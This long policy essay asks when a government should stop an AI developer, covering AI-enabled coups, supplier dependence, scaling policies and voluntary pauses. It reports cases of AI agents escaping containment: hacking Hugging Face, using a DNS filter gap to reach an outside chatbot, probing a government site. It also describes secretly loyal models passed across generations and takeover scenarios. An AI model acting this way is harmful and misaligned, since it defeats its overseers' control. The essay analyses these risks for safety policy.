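The incident supports the beginning of this story, since agents gained administrator access at OpenAI and the company took days to notice. There is no comparable evidence for the later steps, which depend on choices people haven't made yet, above all how much work companies and armies will give to AI systems and how closely they will check it. Cotra's estimate is therefore better read as a statement about how fast the agents' ambition and cooperation have grown than about how close a government is to falling.

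Even so, a few quiet months would not refute it. Cotra warns that later agents could hide their tracks better, and that there may not be another warning as clear. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

### Why coups have needed people

In a coup, by contrast, the AI does what the people controlling it want. Political scientists usually define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control to AI suppliers, uses a similar definition and notes that coordination among AI systems does not by itself make an event a coup. Under a strict reading, even the head of an AI company could not stage a coup without accomplices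 in government.

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, uses a wider definition that covers any small group seizing power over a state, whether its members are a developer's executives, heads of state or military officials.

According to the paper, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if they could keep other forces from intervening. But even a few battalions include many people, and each of them can refuse to take part. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

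In established democracies, most soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone plotting a coup therefore risks exposure by approaching them and cannot count on anyone to follow. Civil servants can delay an order or tell the press about it, and workers can strike if the coup succeeds. A leader who wants to hold power has to keep all these people at least minimally content.

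Replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems would remove this check unless someone deliberately built it into the systems. The plotter would need only to control the systems' instructions instead of persuading thousands of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case of a dictator whose automated army and police force are completely loyal and put down any uprising.

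Armies may replace human operators with AI even if no one is planning a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will find AI systems faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and that declining to adopt them may look irresponsible. The paper also notes that human control helped prevent nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI can leave room for the same kind of disobedience.

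Engineers could train a military system to refuse illegal orders. However, the law is often unclear when refusal would matter most, such as in a constitutional crisis where two authorities each claim to be in charge. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that can overrule them. And whoever trains the system decides when it will refuse, a decision that human soldiers each make according to their own conscience.

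### Three things that make an AI-enabled coup more likely

The simplest of the three risk factors in Forethought's paper is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. Inside an AI developer, this could begin with a reasonable business decision. For example, a company might replace its senior engineers with an AI system that follows every legal instruction. Some staff might ask for ethical limits too, but managers might reject them because they would slow the work. The system would then follow unethical instructions as long as they were legal, and the paper notes that hiding a loyalty in the next model may not be illegal.

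The second factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workers to make the next generation of models loyal to that executive, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. An army might eventually buy drones or command software designed by AI systems with the hidden loyalty. The army would test what it bought, but the tampering would have happened years earlier inside the company. Auditors might also miss the loyalty because their AI is weaker than the developer's, or because they have too little access to the model and its training data.

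The third is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The paper estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. If only a handful of executives had unrestricted access to such a system, they might use it to hack the army's automated weapons. One flaw could expose many weapons at once if the same AI had designed them all. The executives might also build their own weapons in automated factories. Private armies have always been slow to assemble and hard to hide because they need so many people.

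A developer could also use its exclusive access to concentrate power lawfully. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leading company could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an enormous scale or shaping regulation in its own favour.

The factors reinforce each other. Openly obedient AI workers could build a secret loyalty into a model without any human engineer knowing, and executives with exclusive access to the best models could hide it from auditors.

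These scenarios are hypothetical, and no developer is known to have attempted one. According to the paper, published in April 2025, each factor requires AI far beyond the systems of that time. The two kinds of loyalty also require armies or governments to put AI in important positions. A developer's human staff can object or leak. Perez notes that 1,293 employees of frontier developers signed a public statement in July 2026 calling for an international capacity to control the pace of AI development. Employees willing to sign such a statement might well report a plot, but a developer that automates its research will employ fewer of them.

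The paper's remedies therefore mostly aim to divide control of AI among several parties. It recommends that armies use AI from more than one developer and that nobody be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A government that followed this advice would find it much harder to argue that any one developer could overthrow it.

### Attacks by outsiders

Outsiders can turn a model against a state even if the model's developer is honest and otherwise keeps control of it. They can bypass the model's safeguards with a jailbreak, or steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Christiano told Patel that if a developer produced very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, the system or the techniques for building it would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen.

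Criminals have already carried out a serious attack on a state's services without advanced AI. In April 2022 the group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, which had to shut down its tax and customs systems. Conti announced that it meant to overthrow the government. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency in May, but the presidency, courts and legislature kept working.

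Most attacks on essential services would probably be like this, harming the public greatly and the state to some extent, but not transferring power. An attack would endanger the state itself if it disabled several institutions at once, or kept them down for longer than the country could manage without them. Automated armies would increase the danger further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a successful cyber-attack on such an army can give the attacker control of it, whereas bombing it only destroys it.

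The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence for this route than for loss of control. Agents that can break into a capable technology company while trying to pass a test could presumably break into one for a person who asked them to. That person would supply the hostile aim the agents lacked. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon, which makes the danger more credible but harder to blame on a single developer.

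### Dependence on one supplier

A developer could gain power over a government without attacking it or breaking any law. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a state whose officials keep the right to sign decisions, while the AI systems they rely on determine which policies are possible. Suppose a government uses one developer's model to assess taxes, pay benefits and plan military supplies, and has let go most of the staff who did this work. If the developer threatens to withdraw the model or refuses to support a new policy, ministers may have to give way. Elected officials would then have less control over policy, even though elections would still take place.

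Governments have already faced this problem with satellite internet. In 2022 Ukraine's armed forces relied on Starlink, the internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused a request to switch the service on near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Whatever the merits of his refusal, a private citizen had decided whether a country at war could carry out an operation.

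Other governments learned a similar lesson when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, although the US government had forced the company to do so. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, foreign leaders at the G7 summit reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their access to advanced models.

Every government depends on suppliers, and few suppliers dictate terms. A company that makes fighter aircraft has a strong position in negotiations, but the aircraft it has already delivered will keep flying during a dispute. An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers, by contrast, can end the service in minutes. The danger depends mainly on how long the government would need to replace the model and how much damage would occur in the meantime.

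A stop order is a poor remedy for dependence because it would cut off the service the government depends on. Dependence also makes the state less able to respond to the other dangers. Officials who cannot pay pensions without a developer's model will hesitate to suspend it, even with good evidence that it is out of control. Buying from several suppliers and keeping enough staff to do the essential work by hand would help with both problems.

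### Three years, or much longer?

How urgent these dangers are depends on how soon AI systems could do such things. In Toronto, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said the risk was hard to quantify, but called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. His earlier views make the warning more persuasive. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that the technology would take off fairly gradually and be made safe.

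His forecast depends on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. He thinks developers would probably lose control at some point. They might also be unable to slow down, for fear that someone would steal the system and continue.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and hospitals changed how they run them. Two of the three had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet,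 which changed the world over decades, and that organisations adopt it especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

They also question how close AI is to doing its own research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If agents begin to pass, the case against a sudden intelligence explosion will be much weaker.

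Much of the disagreement is about whether AI needs society's cooperation to become dangerous. Slow adoption protects against the dangers that require this cooperation. If an army takes fifteen years to replace its soldiers with machines, a coup still needs people during that time. A government that automates its tax office slowly also takes longer to become dependent on a supplier.

But slow adoption gives much less protection against AI systems that can use existing infrastructure. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not need any organisation to adopt them, because OpenAI had already given them computers to work on. Criminals do not need a regulator's approval to use a stolen model. Slow institutions may even be easier to attack, because they take longer to fix old software. However, an attacker who breaks into a government's computers still has to govern, or at least keep power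 stations and food supplies working, and that could take longer than the attack.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore give good reasons to doubt that an AI-run state is three years away, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI could do serious damage to a state in that time. They expect change to be slow but still want a range of defences, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Paper ballots and manual controls at power stations would be examples.

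The second premise could be true on either timetable, but the timetable matters for deciding what to do. On Christiano's view, a government that waits for ordinary legislation may act too late. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the government probably has time to strengthen its institutions first, and an early stop order would give up benefits for little extra safety.

### A persuasive chatbot before an election

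If tens of millions of voters used the same chatbot and it steered them towards one candidate in the last weeks of a campaign, even a small effect could decide a close race. In the 2000 US presidential election, the official margin in Florida was 537 votes.

Changing an election's result doesn't necessarily damage the election as an institution, though. Newspapers have endorsed candidates for centuries, and campaigns exist to persuade voters. If citizens can still vote, officials count the ballots honestly and the losers can win next time, the institution has survived. A chatbot that told one party's supporters the wrong polling date would damage it by stopping people from voting. A chatbot's hidden political bias is harder to classify, because voters can't discount it the way they can discount the bias of a newspaper whose politics they know.

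Persuasion is most dangerous as one part of a larger plan. In one scenario in Forethought's paper, a leader uses superhuman persuasion to win landslide victories, then uses surveillance and selective prosecution so that nobody can reverse them.

Government action to protect an election can also damage it. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated online campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The court believed it was protecting the vote, but critics thought the judges had cancelled a result they disliked. A stop order against a chatbot during a campaign would raise the same suspicion, especially if the government issuing it was seeking re-election. It would be safer to require developers to disclose political instructions and let outsiders test for bias well before the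 vote.

### A firm that refuses military work

In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, much as it turned to OpenAI after its dispute with Anthropic. When a company refuses like this, the armed forces lose one supplier's help but can still do their job.

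The case is harder if the army already relies on the developer. If a company withdrew its model during a battle, even for sound moral reasons, it could cause deaths and perhaps defeat in the war. Governments can reduce this risk by requiring long notice of withdrawal in their contracts and keeping a second supplier ready.

A harder case arises when only one developer has a system that can defend the country against a new kind of attack, and it refuses to supply it. The armed forces might then be unable to protect the state, so the refusal would endanger a national institution. But closing the company would leave the country just as defenceless. The government would want to make the developer work for it, and the power to forbid dangerous activity does not include that.

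## When a developer is too risky to continue, and why it may not stop itself

Evidence of danger can concern a model, a release or a developer. A model's danger depends on what it can do, a release's on who receives the model and how well its safeguards work, and a developer's on how it behaves over time. Officials who confuse the three may close a careful company over one bad product, or ban only the product when the company is careless and could go on to build a worse one.

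### What officials would need to know

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's own safety rules. Such a finding comes from testing what a model can do and doesn't count against the developer, since a careless company might never have run the tests.

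Officials judging a release also have to look at its safeguards and customers. Perez describes a model that Anthropic released in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Officials would need evidence of how easily users can get round the filters and who has access to Mythos 5.

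The evidence about a developer is its record, including incident logs and the dates when managers learned of a problem and when they told anyone outside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on this kind of evidence when it closed the Peach Bottom plant because operators were sleeping on duty. An order against a whole AI developer makes sense only in a similar situation, where withdrawing one model or improving its filters would leave the main problem in place.

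### Four signs that a developer is too risky

Repeated containment failures are the most visible sign that a developer is too risky to continue. OpenAI had several by September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June. In July, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which matches web addresses to machines. It used the gap to contact a chatbot outside the company.

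Whether the same kind of failure returns after a developer has tried to fix it is a better test than the number of incidents. OpenAI does badly on this test. In August it described new controls to keep risky work off the internet, and about a month later a model got through. Counting incidents would be unfair, because a developer that tests its models hard and publishes the results will seem worse than one that does neither. Other developers have had incidents too. TechSpot says Anthropic's agents hacked three organisations after escaping a test environment, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to internet access that the models received by mistake.

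Safeguards that lag behind capabilities are a second sign, and officials can measure the gap. They can check which activities the developer monitors, how quickly it raises an alert and how quickly it can stop the model. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Detection was much faster by September, when, according to TechSpot, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since built a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That corrects the September fault, as long as someone gives the order.

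Concealment from officials is more serious than either of these, because the government learns of most failures from the developer. If the developer hides some of them, officials can't trust the rest of its record. Australian authorities heard about the June breach only in September. The delay looks bad but doesn't prove concealment, because OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, just as it was slow to notice what its agents had done at Hugging Face. To tell a cover-up from poor monitoring, investigators would need internal records showing who knew about the breach and when.

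The last sign is a developer's refusal to pause when its own rules require it. Holding a developer to a standard it chose should be the fairest test, though the two sides may disagree about whether the danger exists. Before the June order against Anthropic, the government's side said it had asked the company to close a way round Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. As Rozenshtein recounts, Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. A developer that is right about the facts has good reason to refuse, so refusal is strong evidence only after someone independent has examined the technical dispute.

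No single sign would justify closing a company. A developer whose models sometimes escape, but which reports each escape promptly and stops its own work, probably needs closer supervision. The case for a stop order is much stronger if the developer also hides incidents or continues its work despite them.

### Responsible scaling policies

The argument for stopping a developer also assumes that the developer can't be relied on to stop itself. Many developers promised to stop themselves in documents called responsible scaling policies. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Christiano, who then headed the Alignment Research Center and was urging companies to adopt these policies, explained the idea to Patel. The developer names the threats that concern it and the capabilities that would make them real. It also states which test results would show that a model has such a capability,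 and what protection the model would then need. For example, if a model could help an attacker cause a catastrophe, the developer might have to guard the weights against theft. If the developer can't provide the protection, it pauses until it can.

Such a policy doesn't have to lead to many pauses. Christiano pointed out that a developer can improve its protection before a model reaches the next level of danger. He thought GPT-4, the leading model at the time, posed little catastrophic risk, so the immediate task was to notice when that changed.

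Patel asked whether these policies would just slow down the most responsible companies. Christiano conceded that the policies might not hold. Ideally, he said, a developer might want to keep the risk to one or two percent. But if others were behaving unsafely, it might decide that "larger compromises" were worthwhile, because holding back would not stop someone else from causing a disaster.

An AI developer may continue despite a high combined risk from the industry because stopping alone would reduce that risk only slightly. Suppose five companies each run an independent 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 23 percent. If one company stops, the risk falls only to about 19 percent, and that company loses its place in the market. All five might therefore continue, even though each would prefer that they all stopped. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or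 dishonest. It also suggests that a rule for every developer would reduce the risk much more than an order against one.

Christiano still thought the policies were worth having, because they would give the public a clear statement of what a careful developer considers necessary. That statement could later become a model for regulation.

### What became of the promises

This last hope has partly come true. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which examined the policies that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, notes that new laws increasingly build these policies into their reporting requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A developer that ignores its published policy may now have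 to answer to regulators as well as critics.

The promises to pause have been less secure. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution, dropped its commitment to halt training whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate protection in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This was the compromise Christiano had described.

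OpenAI has kept the limits in its policy, the Preparedness Framework, but they leave a lot to the company's judgment. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) restricted the release or development of models according to their level of risk. *Preparedness Framework v2*, adopted in April 2025, forbids releasing a model at the "High" level until the company has "sufficiently" reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders, who have the most to lose from a delay, decide whether the rules require one. They can reject the group's advice, under the oversight of a board committee.

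Astra was a test of the Critical rule, and OpenAI largely followed it. After concluding on August 7 that the model might be at that level, the company monitored all of Astra's work with tools and suspended many tasks until it could move them to more secure systems. It also announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which, Axios notes, dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. The changes OpenAI announced at the time were stricter, but a company that can rewrite its rules when they first matter could also weaken them.

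### OpenAI's two pauses

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the safeguards. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must also pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

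OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a developer can stop without an order, because OpenAI bore real costs while its main rival carried on. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign and a possible guide for the future.

But the August pause was narrow, and it came after agents had attacked another company. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had recently left. Freedman also said the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check the models' behaviour from inside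 the company. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong reason to avoid long delays.

The second pause followed the escape on September 20 and lasted until October 1. It was wider than the first, covering training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also abandoned training the model that had escaped and planned to start again with better safeguards. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

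OpenAI then moved training to offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways of communicating between supposedly isolated tasks among the results. It was better to find these weaknesses in a test than in an accident, but the results also show how much the decision to resume depends on thorough testing. In October, OpenAI alone decided when the tests were good enough.

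### Safety cases and internal vetoes

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

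In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how the process would work. One team writes the safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the first team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training run. The run pauses automatically if nobody answers an alert in time. OpenAI also promises to give auditors enough access to check the case and to publish its findings after serious incidents. By November, the company had described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

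These rules are a clear improvement on a system in which leaders could overrule their advisers. If several people each hold a veto, one cautious person is enough to stop a run. But they all work for OpenAI, which can replace them or change the rules. The arrangement protects well against haste and honest mistakes, but less well against a decision by the company's leaders or investors that stopping would cost too much.

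### Developers who ask for limits

Some of the strongest evidence that developers can't be relied on to stop comes from their own staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement with 1,293 signatures, warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

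The signers included senior leaders such as Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked for the ability to slow the whole field, which is different from a power to close one company. OpenAI's pause a few weeks later showed that a developer can resist competitive pressure for at least two weeks. John Schulman, a signer and chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government became involved.

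In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei had already asked for a government power to block releases. Under the proposal, the United States would regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Outside experts would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei wanted to limit the power to these four dangers and to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

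Such a power would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released them. Amodei accepted that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

By September Amodei was more worried, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a determined group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could hijack computers across much of the internet, form them into a lasting network and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He objected to earlier calls for a pause, such as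 the one in 2023, because he thought models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these problems from them.

The essay set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress.
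3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other developers. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the essay the same day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The essay proposed legislation that would include outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends entirely on the beliefs of the company's leaders, who have devoted their careers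 and much of their wealth to the opposite view. A government that considered the danger real could hardly treat Amodei's statement as a guarantee.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so this is again a plan to pace development.

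### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Agreements of this kind may be illegal. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. The subscribers would have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives can praise the same essay without making one.

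Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, but Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one.

Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit doesn't prevent a developer from pausing on its own, as OpenAI did in August and again in September without needing anyone's permission. But the lawsuit makes it riskier for companies to promise each other that they will all slow down, and only a joint pause removes their fear of falling behind. A government could solve this problem with a binding rule for every developer, since the companies would then not need an agreement among themselves.

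### Do the leading companies gain?

Critics suspect that established developers want rules because they expect to benefit from them. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf's objection, that an industry shouldn't police itself, doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere.

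Amodei's own essay somewhat supports this suspicion, since it promises that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Safety rules can also be so expensive that new companies can't enter the market.

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The details of the proposals are the best reply. The June plan would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies, and its tests would apply to Anthropic too. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could also embarrass the company that invited them. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would probably have asked for rules that were easier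 on itself.

The suspicion, if justified, is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and says an unrestrained race for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Legislators could accept a developer's warning and still set the threshold, choose the evaluators and set penalties without the developer's approval.

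### Are voluntary pauses enough?

Voluntary pauses have advantages over orders. OpenAI's engineers could see the alerts as they came in, and in September they stopped the run within hours, long before an official could have collected evidence and defended an order in court. A harsh government might also make developers less open, because managers would be tempted to call an escape a minor fault if reporting it could lead to the closure of the company.

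However, OpenAI chose when its pauses began, what they covered and when they ended. Both were short, and neither threatened the company's survival. The pauses are fairly good evidence that a developer will stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident, but weak evidence that it would stop for a year while its rivals continued. A long pause might be necessary if researchers found that they could not control the next generation of models. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, as it has called for government measures that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

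The premise that developers can't be relied on to stop is therefore too strong if applied to every danger, but it is persuasive for the most expensive pauses. Perez argues that even a well-paced industry will produce some systems that someone has to stop, and that American law doesn't yet establish who may stop them. It would be reasonable to let the developer, which usually learns of a danger first, make the first decision, and to give the government power to act if the developer refuses to stop or resumes too early.

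A public check may be most useful when a developer decides whether to resume. At Peach Bottom, the owner could not restart the reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was satisfied. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI in October, the company could still have stopped its models immediately, but someone outside the company would have had to examine the new safeguards before training resumed.

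## What evidence should trigger a stop

A government that can overrule a developer's decision to continue needs a standard for how much evidence justifies doing so. The standard should be high enough that officials can't close a company on a hunch, but low enough that they can act before the damage is done. American officials had little guidance on this in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it or by what standard.

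### Five kinds of trigger

Officials could base a stop order on a measured capability, a failed safeguard, an incident, a developer's refusal to cooperate, or its hostile intent.

| Trigger | What officials would have to find | When it fires | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended networks | Earliest, often before release | Stopping a model that would have done no harm |
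| Failed safeguard | A filter, monitor or containment barrier did not work | Usually before anyone suffers harm | Treating a common flaw as a sign of special danger |
| Actual incident | A system caused harm or escaped control | Latest | Acting too late, or blaming the wrong cause |
| Non-cooperation | The developer hid evidence, barred inspectors or defied an instruction | Whenever officials ask for something | Punishing a developer that was right about the facts |
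| Hostile intent | The developer's leaders plan to overpower the state | Early, if anyone discovers the plan | Missing a hidden plan, or taking a boast for one |

Nobody has measured how often these triggers would be wrong, because there have been no AI disasters on the relevant scale to check them against. But some are clearly more prone to error than others.

Measuring what a model can do gives the earliest warning, but probably also the most false alarms. Many models that could help an attacker never do, because their safeguards hold or nobody with a motive gets access. Even this warning can be short, because a developer's models can become more dangerous within months. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, notes that OpenAI rated GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, a low risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but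 by December had rated its newer model o1 a medium risk.

A failed safeguard is good evidence only if such failures are unusual. If outsiders can get round the filters on every leading model, a successful jailbreak doesn't help officials tell a dangerous developer from a safe one.

An actual incident is the least likely of the five kinds of evidence to be a false alarm, and governments have often waited for one before acting. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Waiting is much riskier if the incident could disable the government itself.

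A developer's refusal to provide evidence is harder to excuse than a refusal to obey, which may be justified, as Anthropic said its refusal was in June. In Britain, a driver who refuses a breath test without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, so refusing is no better than failing. A similar rule for AI developers would let officials stop a company that barred inspectors, without guessing what the inspectors would have found.

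Proof of hostile intent would justify a strong response, but officials would almost never have it, because conspirators hide their plans.

### How likely the harm must be

Since officials will rarely be certain, they have to decide how probable a disaster must be before they act. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a stop with its cost. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance of the harm if the government does nothing.
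- L is the size of the harm.
- C is the cost of stopping, including lost business, disruption to customers and delayed benefits.
- e is the share of the expected harm that the stop averts.

Without a stop, the expected harm is p × L. A stop averts a share e of this, so its expected benefit is p × L × e. The government should stop the developer if the benefit is greater than the cost:

p × L × e > C

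Dividing both sides by L × e gives the threshold:

p > C / (L × e)

A larger possible harm lowers the threshold, so officials can act on weaker evidence. A more expensive or less effective stop raises it.

### An invented example

Suppose a stop costs $2 billion and would avert half the expected harm from a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The threshold probability of disaster is then $2 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.4 percent. All figures in this example are invented.

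Suppose also that one developer in a thousand is on course to cause the disaster. This starting probability, called the prior, is 0.1 percent, so officials shouldn't stop a developer they know nothing else about. They then receive a warning sign, perhaps an alarming test result, that appears in 90 percent of dangerous cases but also in 5 percent of harmless ones.

In 100,000 such cases, 100 would be dangerous, and the sign would appear in 90 of them. It would also appear in 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 5,085 warnings, about 1.8 percent, would be genuine. That is well above the 0.4 percent threshold, so under the rule the government would stop every developer that shows the sign, although about 98 percent of the stops would be unnecessary. On average, each stop would cost $2 billion and prevent almost $9 billion in harm.

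Governments sometimes accept such odds. Ortega notes that aviation officials shut down US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. They grounded thousands of harmless flights because terrorists had hijacked a few others.

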